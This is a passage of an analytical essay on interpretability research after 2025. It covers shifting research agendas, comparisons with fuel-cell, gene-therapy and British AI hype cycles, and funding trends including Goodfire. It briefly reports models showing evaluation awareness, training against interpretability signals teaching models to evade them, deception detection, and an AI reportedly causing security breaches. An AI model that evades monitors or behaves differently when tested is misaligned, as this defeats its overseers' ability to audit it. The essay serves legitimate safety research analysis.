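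By measures of this kind, circuits have become far simpler. The 2022 study of how GPT-2 small chose between "Mary" and "John" found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out a large part of the model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test of whether the circuit is sufficient.

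This is impressive, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones with sparse connections, which should make them easier to understand. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. The team next hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might help researchers learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Both are far less advanced than the models that companies were selling in 2025.

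Gao also reports that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that the field won't run out of tests, which is a fair reply to the complaint that it can't tell good work from bad. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the field has achieved little. It would help to know whether gains on the weaker tests eventually lead to gains on the strongest ones, but the scores can't show this while they are all zero.

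Gao and Google DeepMind disagree less than the titles suggest. Both want empirical feedback and accept that undirected exploration sometimes leads to useful results. Nanda and colleagues would even welcome ambitious reverse engineering if it produced a method that verifiably worked. But they would judge it by what it allows people to do, while Gao is willing to judge it by how faithfully it explains the model. This difference matters most in the years before an explanation becomes useful, when only Gao's standard can show progress.

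One commenter on Gao's essay argued that the goal makes little sense because no person could hold all the details of an AI system in mind. A weaker goal is for someone to be able to answer any question about the system given enough time. The commenter saw a similar problem there, because a perfect answer requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find good explanations for every small region of the data but no single explanation for the whole. Those explanations would be enough to account for many individual incidents, but an auditor would still be unsure about any input between the regions.

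These objections are strong against the goal of complete understanding but much weaker against continuing the research. The first commenter still wanted most of it to continue, partly because it seemed likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter made a better case for it than Gao had, arguing that all practical methods are limited because optimising against an interpretability signal encourages models to evade it, much as Nanda had warned about training. A deeper understanding might raise that limit by letting developers correct the cause of a problem instead of selecting against its symptoms. This commenter thought the work was worth funding if ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, could produce useful results. Sina reports that Anthropic's team has already used AI research agents to locate some of the components involved in alignment problems.

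In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, Richard Ngo objected to the ten-year horizon, arguing much as he had in 2023 that nobody can list the benefits of a scientific breakthrough in advance. He also worried that practical interpretability would drift from making models safer to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues concede that Ngo's side might be right about breakthroughs, and that members of their own team disagree about how much undirected research to do. They argue that the next researcher to choose a topic should lean toward practical work because so many others prefer basic science, a reason that would no longer hold if enough people followed the advice.

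Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, looked for a way to combine the two approaches in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He thought that practical work neglected how networks build complicated ideas out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious programme was indirect and possibly hopeless. He proposed training an AI assistant to do the interpreting by giving it a task it could do well only by learning how another model works, such as predicting the effects of changing that model's internal activity.

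In his team's version, called a Predictive Concept Decoder, one part of the assistant compresses the studied model's activity into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. If the assistant's answer is that the model recognised that it was being tested, an investigator can check whether any concept on the list supports the answer. Activation oracles produce no such list, which is one reason their answers are hard to check.

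Steinhardt assumes that with enough data and computation, the assistant would come to understand the studied model completely. But people would still understand only what they could learn from the assistant, so they would have replaced one opaque system with another that is better at explaining itself. That could be worthwhile, provided people can test the explanations. Of the three positions, his comes closest to describing the tools that attracted attention over the following year, such as NLAs, which also use trained models to interpret other models. He deserves little credit for those tools, however, because other researchers were building activation oracles at the same time.

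### Where the work and the people went

Some of the shift since 2025 is in what researchers call their work. Nanda and colleagues say their new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability. They used to study a model's internals only to understand the model. Their work now includes anything that uses internals, such as steering, and anything that aims at understanding, such as reading a model's reasoning. A researcher could move from SAEs to the shutdown experiment without changing jobs, and someone counting mechanistic interpretability researchers would either miss the change or record it as a departure.

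At Google DeepMind, the new agenda included reading through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. The team found some evaluation awareness and odd signs of frustration, such as the line "My trust in reality is fading". The team did not drop its older tools immediately, and three weeks after the announcement it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and similar tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

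Anthropic's change started with a small group. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues said Lindsey's team had five people, and a year later Lindsey announced similar priorities for Anthropic's whole interpretability team. Google DeepMind made its announcement a year earlier, but took its leading example from people at Anthropic who were already working in this way, so the order of the announcements is a poor guide to who changed first. Lindsey also commented on drafts of both the Google DeepMind post and Gao's reply. These links make it hard to treat Anthropic's later decision as independent support for Google DeepMind's, or to tell whether the first announcement influenced the second.

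Some of the Anthropic team's work still has no obvious safety use. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey judged their improved Jacobian lens by how reliably it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. This is a test of understanding, and researchers who focused on reconstruction in 2024 would have been comfortable with it.

Training programmes probably spread the new approach faster than job moves do, because when a few mentors change their minds, each new group of students starts out with different questions. Several of the projects that Nanda and colleagues present as examples to follow, including the backtracking study, came from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Lindsey supervised the project on the Assistant's character through the same programme, and the improved Jacobian lens came from a fellowship at Anthropic.

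Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives the best available estimate of how many researchers do pragmatic work, 30 to 60 full-time. Nanda said in July that the whole field had grown to a couple of hundred people. If that means 200, 15% to 30% of them were doing pragmatic work by the end of 2025, which agrees with his team's impression that most researchers were not.

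But *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is based on only about two hours of work per entry, by people who say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. The names it lists under pragmatic interpretability include Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. One of the listed papers, the auditing study from March 2025, has 35 authors, many of whom mainly do other things. The estimate also dates from the month of Google DeepMind's announcement, so it isn't evidence of a shift, though later estimates could be compared with it to measure one.

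Ambitious work has continued elsewhere. Gao's team at OpenAI was still simplifying circuits when Google DeepMind changed course, and one reader of the essay thought it healthy for the two companies to pursue different approaches. In January 2026, the AlgZoo project presented models that nobody had yet interpreted, even though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters. In June, participants in a workshop on using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability published a retrospective. In October, Cammarata's essay on readable neurons gave a new starting point to researchers who still hoped to understand whole networks.

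## What happened in other fields after large promises were scaled back

Fields have fared very differently after large promises were scaled back. German companies kept developing fuel cells for buildings after enthusiasm for them faded, while British AI researchers lost much of their funding for basic research and waited about ten years for it to return. The length of a recovery also depends on how it is measured, because funding and staff can return long before a technology does what its promoters said it would.

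### Fuel cells for buildings

Stationary fuel cells can use hydrogen to supply buildings with heat and electricity. Press attention to them in German-speaking Europe peaked in 2001, and people then became less optimistic about the market and expected it to arrive later. *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) found that innovation continued, contrary to the strong account of hype and disappointment, in which companies and funders soon leave.

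Their preliminary figures cover ten industrial projects in Germany. By about 2006 they had no news of two, one of which had lost its consortium. Others had gone on to further tests. Hexis, which made heating systems, had installed more than 100 units of one model and was testing four of a newer one. MTU had moved from demonstration plants to a small production series. Public funding continued, and a new national programme was due to add about €50 million a year.

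Konrad and Ruef explain this partly by distinguishing between levels of expectation. A company may expect to sell a particular heater by a certain year, an industry may expect fuel cells to heat many homes, and a society may expect to need cleaner and more secure energy. After 2001 people lowered their hopes for the fuel-cell market but still believed that cleaner and more secure energy was needed. While hopes were high, supporters had also turned the promise into what van Lente calls a requirement, by setting up research programmes, associations and networks that gave people reasons to carry on.

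Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that how strongly organisations reacted depended on how the technology fitted their strategy, how much they relied on outside approval, and what role they played in the field. For instance, a boiler maker with other products to sell can wait, while a start-up may need investors who have read the discouraging news.

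Konrad and Ruef's data end about five years after the peak. They show that work continued after a disappointment, but not that those who continued it ever found a large market.

### Hydrogen cars and their rival

Fuel cells for cars fared worse, although the basic technology was much the same. Daimler and other carmakers had talked of bringing hydrogen cars to market in 2004. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (2012), a summary from the Austrian Science Fund, describes a study that drew on press reports, surveys at specialist conferences and 30 interviews. The researchers traced the excitement to a chain of hopes. Fuel cells would power cars, the cars would be part of a hydrogen economy, and that economy would help to solve climate change and dependence on oil. Each link made the technology more attractive, but also made people more disappointed when the cars were late.

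Some of the hope had begun to move to battery cars as early as 2003. *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* (Bakker and Budde) reports that after ten years of hype, the hydrogen community struggled to raise research money, especially from private sources, and its members blamed their own overpromising. *Technological hype and disappointment* (Bakker and Budde, 2012) adds that the disappointment did the most harm where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. This is consistent with the evidence on stationary fuel cells, which had such institutions and where work continued.

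Battery cars had also been through a collapse. According to the project's final report, published by the Austrian fund FWF, California required large carmakers in the early 1990s to make a share of their vehicles zero-emission. General Motors and others built electric cars, but within a few years people regarded them as a failure. When the project ended in 2010, interest in battery cars was high again and interest in fuel cells was moderate. Someone trying to say in the late 1990s which of the two technologies was finished would probably have chosen the wrong one.

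### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by changing a patient's genes, for example by adding a working copy of a faulty one. Hopes were already high in 1989, when researchers identified the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. *Is Cystic Fibrosis Genetic Medicine's Canary?* (2011) reports that many people expected that patients would inhale working genes and the disease would effectively disappear.

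Experts were more cautious by the middle of the next decade. In the sixth year of trials, The Scientist's *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype* reported more than 100 trials with nearly 600 patients, but also that many biomedical researchers thought the field was still immature. Wilson, who led gene-therapy research at the University of Pennsylvania, expected a productive period of mainly basic research. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health also criticised the field. In The Scientist's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, an executive at the biotechnology company Genzyme said that businesses need funding and that hype "wouldn't be unheard of".

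In 1999 Helen Blau, then director of Stanford's gene-therapy technology programme, still predicted that the use of gene therapy would increase exponentially within ten years. Zimmer (2012) reports that the field's fortunes collapsed within weeks of her prediction, when a treatment killed Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder, in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

The first US approval came in 2017, for a leukaemia treatment, 18 years after Gelsinger's death and 28 years after the cystic fibrosis discovery. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of 22 approved gene-therapy products by 2023, and another of more than 100 that also includes cell and RNA therapies.

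The field's public reputation recovered more fully than the evidence justified. Hilberg and colleagues read 176 British and American newspaper articles published between January 2020 and April 2023. They found very few critical voices, despite high prices, failed companies and doubts about how long the benefits last. Newspapers are a poor guide to what doctors or investors believe, but the finding is evidence against the idea that people become permanently more careful after a disappointment.

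### British AI after the Lighthill report

The collapse of British AI began when a funder started to doubt the field's progress. Donald Michie had started a small research group at Edinburgh University in 1963, and a large grant from the Science Research Council helped turn it into a department three years later. By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI researchers weren't delivering what they had promised, and it knew that senior staff at Edinburgh were quarrelling. It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review the field. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Lighthill spent 39 working days on the review and charged £491.40.

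Lighthill approved of much of the work on automation and of research that used computers to study the brain and mind. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which he thought was mostly aimed at building intelligent robots, and he doubted that AI was a valid field. Agar traces this judgement to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

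The council published the report in 1973. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) says that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. Michie defended the field, but Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another of the department's founders, sided with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" for research that used computers to understand the mind, and left for Sussex University in 1974.

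Edinburgh reorganised what remained into a single department and put Michie in a separate unit. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes the department's work over the next ten years, for most of which Howe was its head. The department concentrated on automated reasoning, models of thinking and computer-based learning for children, and began to teach undergraduates. While there, David Warren developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's national computing project of the 1980s. So researchers did important work during the slump, but there were few of them. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the department had only four academic staff by 1979. But two researchers left for computer science that year, so this count overstates how much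 research had stopped.

Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a British response to the Japanese project. Hansard (1984) records a proposed budget of £350 million, of which the government would pay about £200 million. The budget covered advanced information technology in general, and AI got only part of it. Howe says that Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. *Contemporary Cybernetics* summarises an evaluation that called the AI part of Alvey a big success in reviving the subject. The evaluation found that by the time of the Japanese project, probably only one British university department was capable of such research.

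The field's reputation took longer to recover than its funding. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) says that leading researchers named their part of Alvey "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to avoid the stigma of the Lighthill review. Howe, however, thinks practical successes had by then undone the damage, especially the success of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to tasks such as finding faults).

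Some critics had also changed their advice. Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended more staff and better facilities for Edinburgh. Lighthill responded that his own report had helped AI flourish there, while Michie still complained that Lighthill had been unqualified to write it. Brown and Michael would expect rival accounts like these, because each man's version of the past supported what he wanted to happen next.

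Lighthill probably gets too much blame for the decline in funding. The council commissioned the report because it already had doubts, and one of the department's three founders had left in 1970. Without the report, funding might have declined more slowly, but the council is unlikely to have gone on as before.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Research agenda | Funding | Credibility | Recovery |
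|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary fuel cells, after 2001 | Companies redesigned products and continued field tests | Public programmes continued | People expected a later market but still saw a need | No general slump in research by 2007 |
| Hydrogen cars, after the early 2000s | Interest moved to battery cars | Private money became hard to raise | Researchers blamed their own overpromising | None by 2012 |
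| Gene therapy, after 1999 | Researchers kept developing treatments and added new methods such as gene editing | Some companies failed, while others brought products to market | Fell within weeks, but press coverage was very favourable by 2020 | 18 years to the first US approval |
| British AI, after 1973 | Robotics lost ground to reasoning, models of thinking and teaching | Basic research money dried up, then returned with Alvey | Low for about ten years, and researchers adopted a new name | 10 years until large-scale funding returned |

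These cases don't support a standard timetable. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine similarly found that hype patterns vary a lot across internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity (the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance in less extreme cold than earlier superconductors needed). They also concluded that a field's ability to cope depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

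The technology itself can affect how much companies hype it. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel-cell cars, and finds that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation needs new infrastructure. Hybrids can use existing petrol stations, but fuel-cell cars need hydrogen stations, so their makers have to persuade fuel suppliers and governments as well as drivers.

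### What separates collapse from regrouping

A field has a better chance of recovering if people still believe in its broad promise after a specific one has failed. Fuel-cell companies could miss a sales date without making people doubt the need for clean energy. Lighthill, by contrast, attacked the idea of AI as a field, so AI researchers couldn't save their budgets by choosing a nearer goal.

But the hydrogen case shows that a broad promise protects a line of research only as long as no rival seems better able to fulfill it. Drivers and governments still wanted clean cars, and that demand helped battery cars at hydrogen's expense. Rivals therefore matter at least as much as whether the promise survives. Competition may explain why fuel cells did worse in cars than in buildings, but the comparison isn't a clean test, because cars also needed a network of filling stations.

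A field can also benefit from uses other than the one its researchers originally promised. Lighthill spared automation and the study of the mind, and Edinburgh's researchers continued to work on reasoning and learning. Expert systems later gave politicians and companies a reason to fund AI even if nobody built an intelligent robot. In gene therapy, the first US approval was for leukaemia, although early hopes had included curing cystic fibrosis.

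The number of funders probably matters too, but the evidence is thinner, and none of the studies separates this effect from the others. British AI depended heavily on one research council, whereas German fuel-cell developers had support from companies, federal states and the national government. If each funder had a 30% chance of leaving after a disappointment, a field with one funder would have a 30% chance of losing all its funding. With five funders who decided independently, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But funders often watch one another, and if the other four followed the first, the chance would be 30% again.

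It is harder to say whether a field suffers when its researchers move to rivals. Edinburgh's AI department lost Longuet-Higgins to Sussex and two theorists to computer science, but Bushell credits Longuet-Higgins's later work on computer vision with laying the groundwork for much of today's image recognition. At Edinburgh he had also supervised the doctoral thesis of Geoffrey Hinton, who became a pioneer of neural networks. The most valuable research can continue elsewhere even if a department shrinks or a field's name goes out of use.

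### Which cases resemble interpretability

Interpretability's promise is most like that of stationary fuel cells in its structure. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams dropped a specific goal but kept the broad one of making AI safer. The field also has training programmes and shared tools that encourage people to continue. The commitments are less similar, because fuel-cell developers could rely on public programmes that lasted for years, while an AI company can reassign its researchers at short notice.

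Hydrogen cars are the better warning that a rival approach could replace interpretability. A company can remain committed to safety and still drop interpretability if better training, behavioural tests or reading a model's written reasoning seems more promising, although reading written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Interpretability researchers have less reason to exaggerate than hydrogen's promoters had, because one company can use a probe whether or not anyone else does, while hydrogen cars needed a network of filling stations.

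Gene therapy is relevant mainly for what triggered its collapse and how long it took to deliver on its promises. A single death damaged its reputation more than years of expert warnings. The nearest equivalent would be an AI model that passed an interpretability check and then caused serious harm. Companies reduce the risk of similar damage to the field if they treat interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. If ambitious interpretability faced the same 18-year wait, it would succeed well after the date by which Amodei expects very powerful AI, too late for the purpose that first attracted many safety researchers.

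The Lighthill case resembles interpretability most closely in its argument. Lighthill wanted research to be judged against practical problems, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted much the same principle in 2025. A collapse like the one in British AI is less likely in interpretability, though, because these researchers chose the principle themselves and kept working, whereas in Britain an outsider imposed it and a funder then withdrew money.

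Even a voluntary turn to practical work could leave too few people able to do basic research. Britain had perhaps one capable AI department when its government wanted to revive the field. If today's practical tools stopped working on future models, companies might also struggle to find researchers who had kept studying how whole networks compute. Gao's team at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire still do this work, which reduces the risk for now.

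### The fields that nobody studies

The four cases probably make recovery look more common than it is, because researchers seldom study fields that vanished. When a field vanishes, few people are left to interview and no funder wants advice about managing it. The available accounts also tend to come from people who remained in these fields. Howe ran the department he describes, and Williams and colleagues base much of their chronology on his account. Hilberg and colleagues studied gene therapy when its treatments were finally reaching patients.

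Recoveries can seem much more common than they are if scholars write about them more often than failures. Suppose 20 fields scale back a major promise and 5 of them recover, a rate of 25%. If scholars publish studies of 4 of the 5 that recovered but only 3 of the 15 that didn't, then 4 of the 7 published cases are recoveries, or 57%. Gerard, a system administrator who writes about technology, similarly criticises the "hype cycle" chart, which shows a recovery after every disappointment. He argues that most new technologies fail, and that people tend to cite the chart when their favourite technology is at its low point and they have no evidence that it will recover.

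The same bias weakens the evidence for the conditions that seem to separate fields that collapsed from fields that regrouped. Some vanished fields may also have had a popular broad promise, several funders and other possible uses. If many did, these conditions would do little to predict which fields survive. To find out, researchers would have to list fields while hopes for them were still high and then follow every one, including those that vanished.

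## How funding for interpretability has responded

Funding for interpretability did not visibly collapse in the year after Google DeepMind's team scaled back its goals. Investors put three times as much into the start-up Goodfire as in its previous round, and at least one foundation opened a new programme. The purpose of the funding changed more clearly than the amount, and part of that change came before December 2025. Nobody outside the AI companies can calculate total funding, because the companies don't publish what they spend on interpretability.

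### What philanthropists asked for

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for AI alignment research in 2021. Applicants could request up to $1 million for projects of up to two years. Olah wrote one section of the call, *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He wanted methods with "a plausible path to giving a full mechanistic understanding" of neural networks, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had thought to test for.

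Olah suggested fully reverse-engineering one modern network as a milestone, which researchers could demonstrate by, for instance, rebuilding the network with handwritten weights. He estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in the image network InceptionV1. As an early sign of the safety benefit, he cited the discovery of neurons for religion, disability and other traits that people might not have thought to check for bias in CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

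Olah, the person best known for the promise of interpretability, also wrote the six criteria for applicants, which makes this an unusually direct case of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. None of the criteria required applicants to show that interpretability did better than another method.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $16.6 million in awards across the whole call for proposals. It lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability, but gives no individual amounts. Applicants could request up to $1 million, so the six received at most $6 million in total if no award exceeded that limit.

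By 2025 Open Philanthropy's interest had shifted towards practical uses of interpretability. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical AI safety, and seven of the 21 topics concerned making models more transparent. But it warned that interpretability had found few real-world uses and had seldom outperformed black-box methods, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. The only one of the seven topics it marked as a favourite was applying knowledge of a model's internals to realistic tasks.

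Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) required applicants for that topic to compare their methods with the strongest black-box alternatives. Those who wanted to study features had to specify which weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar methods they would tackle. Open Philanthropy still welcomed basic research, including work on toy models, so it did not require every project to be immediately useful.

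Applications closed on April 15, 2025, more than seven months before Google DeepMind's announcement, so the announcement can't have caused this change. Open Philanthropy cited earlier tests, including one in which steering with SAE features did no better than prompting at reducing bias. Learning from disappointing results therefore explains the change better than a public retreat that made funders feel free to doubt.

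In 2026 the foundation Schmidt Sciences started a pilot programme specifically for interpretability. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, to develop ways of detecting and reducing deception in AI models. That goal is narrower than Olah's request for full understanding, but it is still ambitious, because interpretability researchers have promised reliable detection of deceptive models and have not yet delivered it.

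*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes larger grants that Schmidt Sciences also offered, of up to $5 million or more, for research on trustworthy AI in general. These amounts are per project, so they don't show how much the foundation will spend on interpretability in total. *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's description of a research placement, indicates that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team is preparing material for a future call and supporting the founding of new organisations. Coefficient Giving evidently plans to continue funding AI safety, but there is little indication of how much will go to interpretability.

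### Companies and governments

AI companies pay for interpretability research partly to make their models safer and partly to make them more useful. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups that work on it, but he gave no budget. Google DeepMind doesn't publish a budget for its team either. Both companies' teams have changed their priorities, but outsiders can't tell whether either company now spends more or less on interpretability.

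A rough calculation suggests how much this missing figure matters. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), chief executive Eric Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If 150 researchers each cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the field would cost $75 million a year. The cost per person could easily be twice as high at a leading AI company. At the lower estimate, even a third of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have covered only about two months of the field's costs. Changes in company budgets could therefore outweigh everything philanthropists do.

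Governments have mostly supported interpretability as part of broader research programmes. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the US military's research agency. The plan argued that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, but it gave no funding figure for the programme. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with £15 million for research on many aspects of AI alignment, including interpretability. Both announcements came before December 2025, so neither shows how governments responded to the change of direction.

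### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire has been the main test of whether interpretability can support a company with something to sell, as investors require. Less than a year after its founding, it announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, led by Menlo Ventures. The law firm Pillsbury (2025), which advised Goodfire, lists Anthropic, Lightspeed and B Capital among the other investors.

The investors expected somewhat different things. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures spoke of helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and stressed its importance for developing powerful AI responsibly. Goodfire was selling a platform, Ember, which it said gave users direct access to a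 model's "internal thoughts". That description was generous, because researchers were finding the tools unreliable at the time.

Goodfire raised another $150 million on February 5, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). B Capital led the round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The other investors included Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* put the company's total funding at $209 million, so it had raised about $59 million before this round.

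Goodfire's Series B came nine weeks after Google DeepMind's announcement but may not have been a response to it, since investors often negotiate for months. Investors' reasons can also have little to do with research. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* attributes the firm's investment largely to "community & long-term conviction". Work-Bench had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, RippleMatch.

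OpenAI later explored buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026) relayed the report on November 16. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches that summer.

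The $5 billion doesn't count as funding because the purchase was only being explored. It does suggest that safety incidents can create demand for interpretability even after researchers lower their ambitions. OpenAI was also drawn to more ambitious research. Altman took particular interest in Cammarata's work on whether neurons are already readable, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

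### Goodfire's case for optimism

Ho's 2025 essay is the fullest statement of what Goodfire hopes to achieve. He was confident that people could build tools to find a model's problems, trace them to their causes and fix them precisely. He believed this could happen before companies widely deployed superintelligent models, but gave no calendar date. He acknowledged that success wasn't guaranteed and that nobody knew how much of a model's behaviour researchers could ultimately explain.

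He gave several reasons for optimism. Researchers keep finding meaningful structure inside models, and unlike biologists, they can measure and alter everything in the system they study. Methods such as SAEs can find concepts without people specifying them in advance, and AI agents can do much of the tedious work. The field is also young and small, and Ho noted that computer vision and other areas of AI advanced rapidly once they got more people and computing power.

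Goodfire found real evidence of structure in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, when it recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the model's internal activity. But finding one pattern doesn't show that researchers can find most of the patterns that matter, or use them to repair a model. Complete access helps with experiments, but researchers have always had it. Ho's argument about the field's youth has a selection problem, because it compares interpretability with fields that succeeded and leaves out young fields that failed.

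By February 2026, Goodfire had reported results that mattered more to customers. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported that the company had used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It had also found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease, according to the same report, by studying a biological model made by Prima Mente.

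The hallucination result is more relevant to AI safety because it concerns an unwanted behaviour. But the announcement includes no comparison with the best ordinary training method given the same effort. If ordinary training would have reduced hallucinations from 20% to 11% and Goodfire's method reduced them to 10%, the company could truthfully say it had halved them, though interpretability would have contributed only one percentage point. Open Philanthropy's 2025 criteria would have required that comparison.

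Training on interpretability results can also make them less reliable for auditing, as Amodei warned. The risk is smaller with hallucinations, since developers can check many of a model's factual claims independently. It would be much greater if a company used a deception detector to train away deception, then relied on that detector to show that the deception was gone.

The Alzheimer's result fulfils a different promise, microscope AI, which Nanda's discussion group had ranked near the bottom for safety. This may be one of the better uses for a start-up, because medical researchers will pay for a discovery whether or not it makes AI safer. The result will be valuable if the signs help doctors identify the disease in new patients, which can be tested without relying on any theory of neural networks.

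Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners. Its announcement gives no figures for revenue or contract renewals. The partnerships gave investors some evidence that the methods could be useful, but the public has little evidence that the methods support a business worth $1.25 billion.

### Before and after December 2025

| Who pays | Before December 2025 | From December 2025 | Benefit sought |
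|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic was "doubling down", with no published budget | Teams turned to practical work, with no published budget | Safer models and better products |
| Philanthropists | Open Philanthropy awarded $16.6 million for alignment research in 2022 and planned about $40 million for technical safety in 2025 | Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per interpretability project | Full understanding in 2021, useful results in 2025, detection of deception in 2026 |
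| Governments | The UK committed £15 million to alignment research in general, and a US plan named no amount | Unclear | AI that people can rely on |
| Investors in Goodfire | About $59 million | $150 million | Tools to sell and scientific discoveries |

Investment in Goodfire rose, but it is unclear whether other funders spent more on interpretability. Part of any increase would have happened without more interest in interpretability, because spending on AI and AI safety was growing.

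Open Philanthropy's two calls illustrate how to separate the effect of a larger budget from the effect of a larger share. Suppose it divided the 2022 awards equally among the named recipients and the 2025 money equally among its topics. Interpretability's funding would have risen by about $9.2 million, from about $4.2 million (a quarter of $16.6 million) to about $13.3 million (a third of $40 million). With a quarter of the 2025 money, it would still have received $10 million, so the larger budget would account for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The true share in 2025 may well have been less than a third, since Open Philanthropy favoured only one of the seven transparency topics.

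Goodfire's second large round, at $150 million, was three times the size of its first but still small by the standards of the start-up market. The 19 largest rounds in the world in July 2026 each raised at least $300 million, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026). AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 30 American start-ups in various industries that together raised $9.5 billion in the week ending December 5. Spread over a year, Goodfire's $150 million comes to about $2.9 million a week, or 0.03% of that total. One week may be unrepresentative, but with so much money available, a start-up's funding can triple without investors changing their minds about its field.

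### Why payers respond at different speeds

A company can move its interpretability researchers to new work within weeks, and the move may never appear in a budget. The move can also be easy to reverse, so company support is flexible but insecure.

Foundations usually respond more slowly because they commit money for years. A two-year grant that started in August 2025 would continue until August 2027, regardless of what Google DeepMind announced in between. One of Schmidt Sciences' three-year grants could last until late 2029. The wording of a foundation's latest call for proposals is therefore a better guide to its current views than its total payments. By that measure, Open Philanthropy had changed its mind by early 2025.

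Start-ups can also keep going long after enthusiasm fades. If Goodfire spent $50 million a year, its 2026 round would last until early 2029. But investors who bought in at a valuation of $1.25 billion and hope for ten times their money need the company to become worth $12.5 billion, or more if it sells new shares later. A promise to give safety researchers useful clues would hardly justify that valuation. This gives Goodfire a reason to keep promising a new way to design AI while academic and company teams lower their goals. If customers find its tools useful, its investors may not care that it failed to reverse-engineer a whole network.

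The funders are also less independent of one another than they look. Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences and invested in Goodfire, and Anthropic has a large interpretability team and a stake in Goodfire. If Anthropic lost confidence in the field, it could reassign its researchers, and other investors could become more doubtful about Goodfire at the same time. Existing grants would soften the effect for a year or two, mostly for academics.

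## How the credibility of interpretability claims has changed

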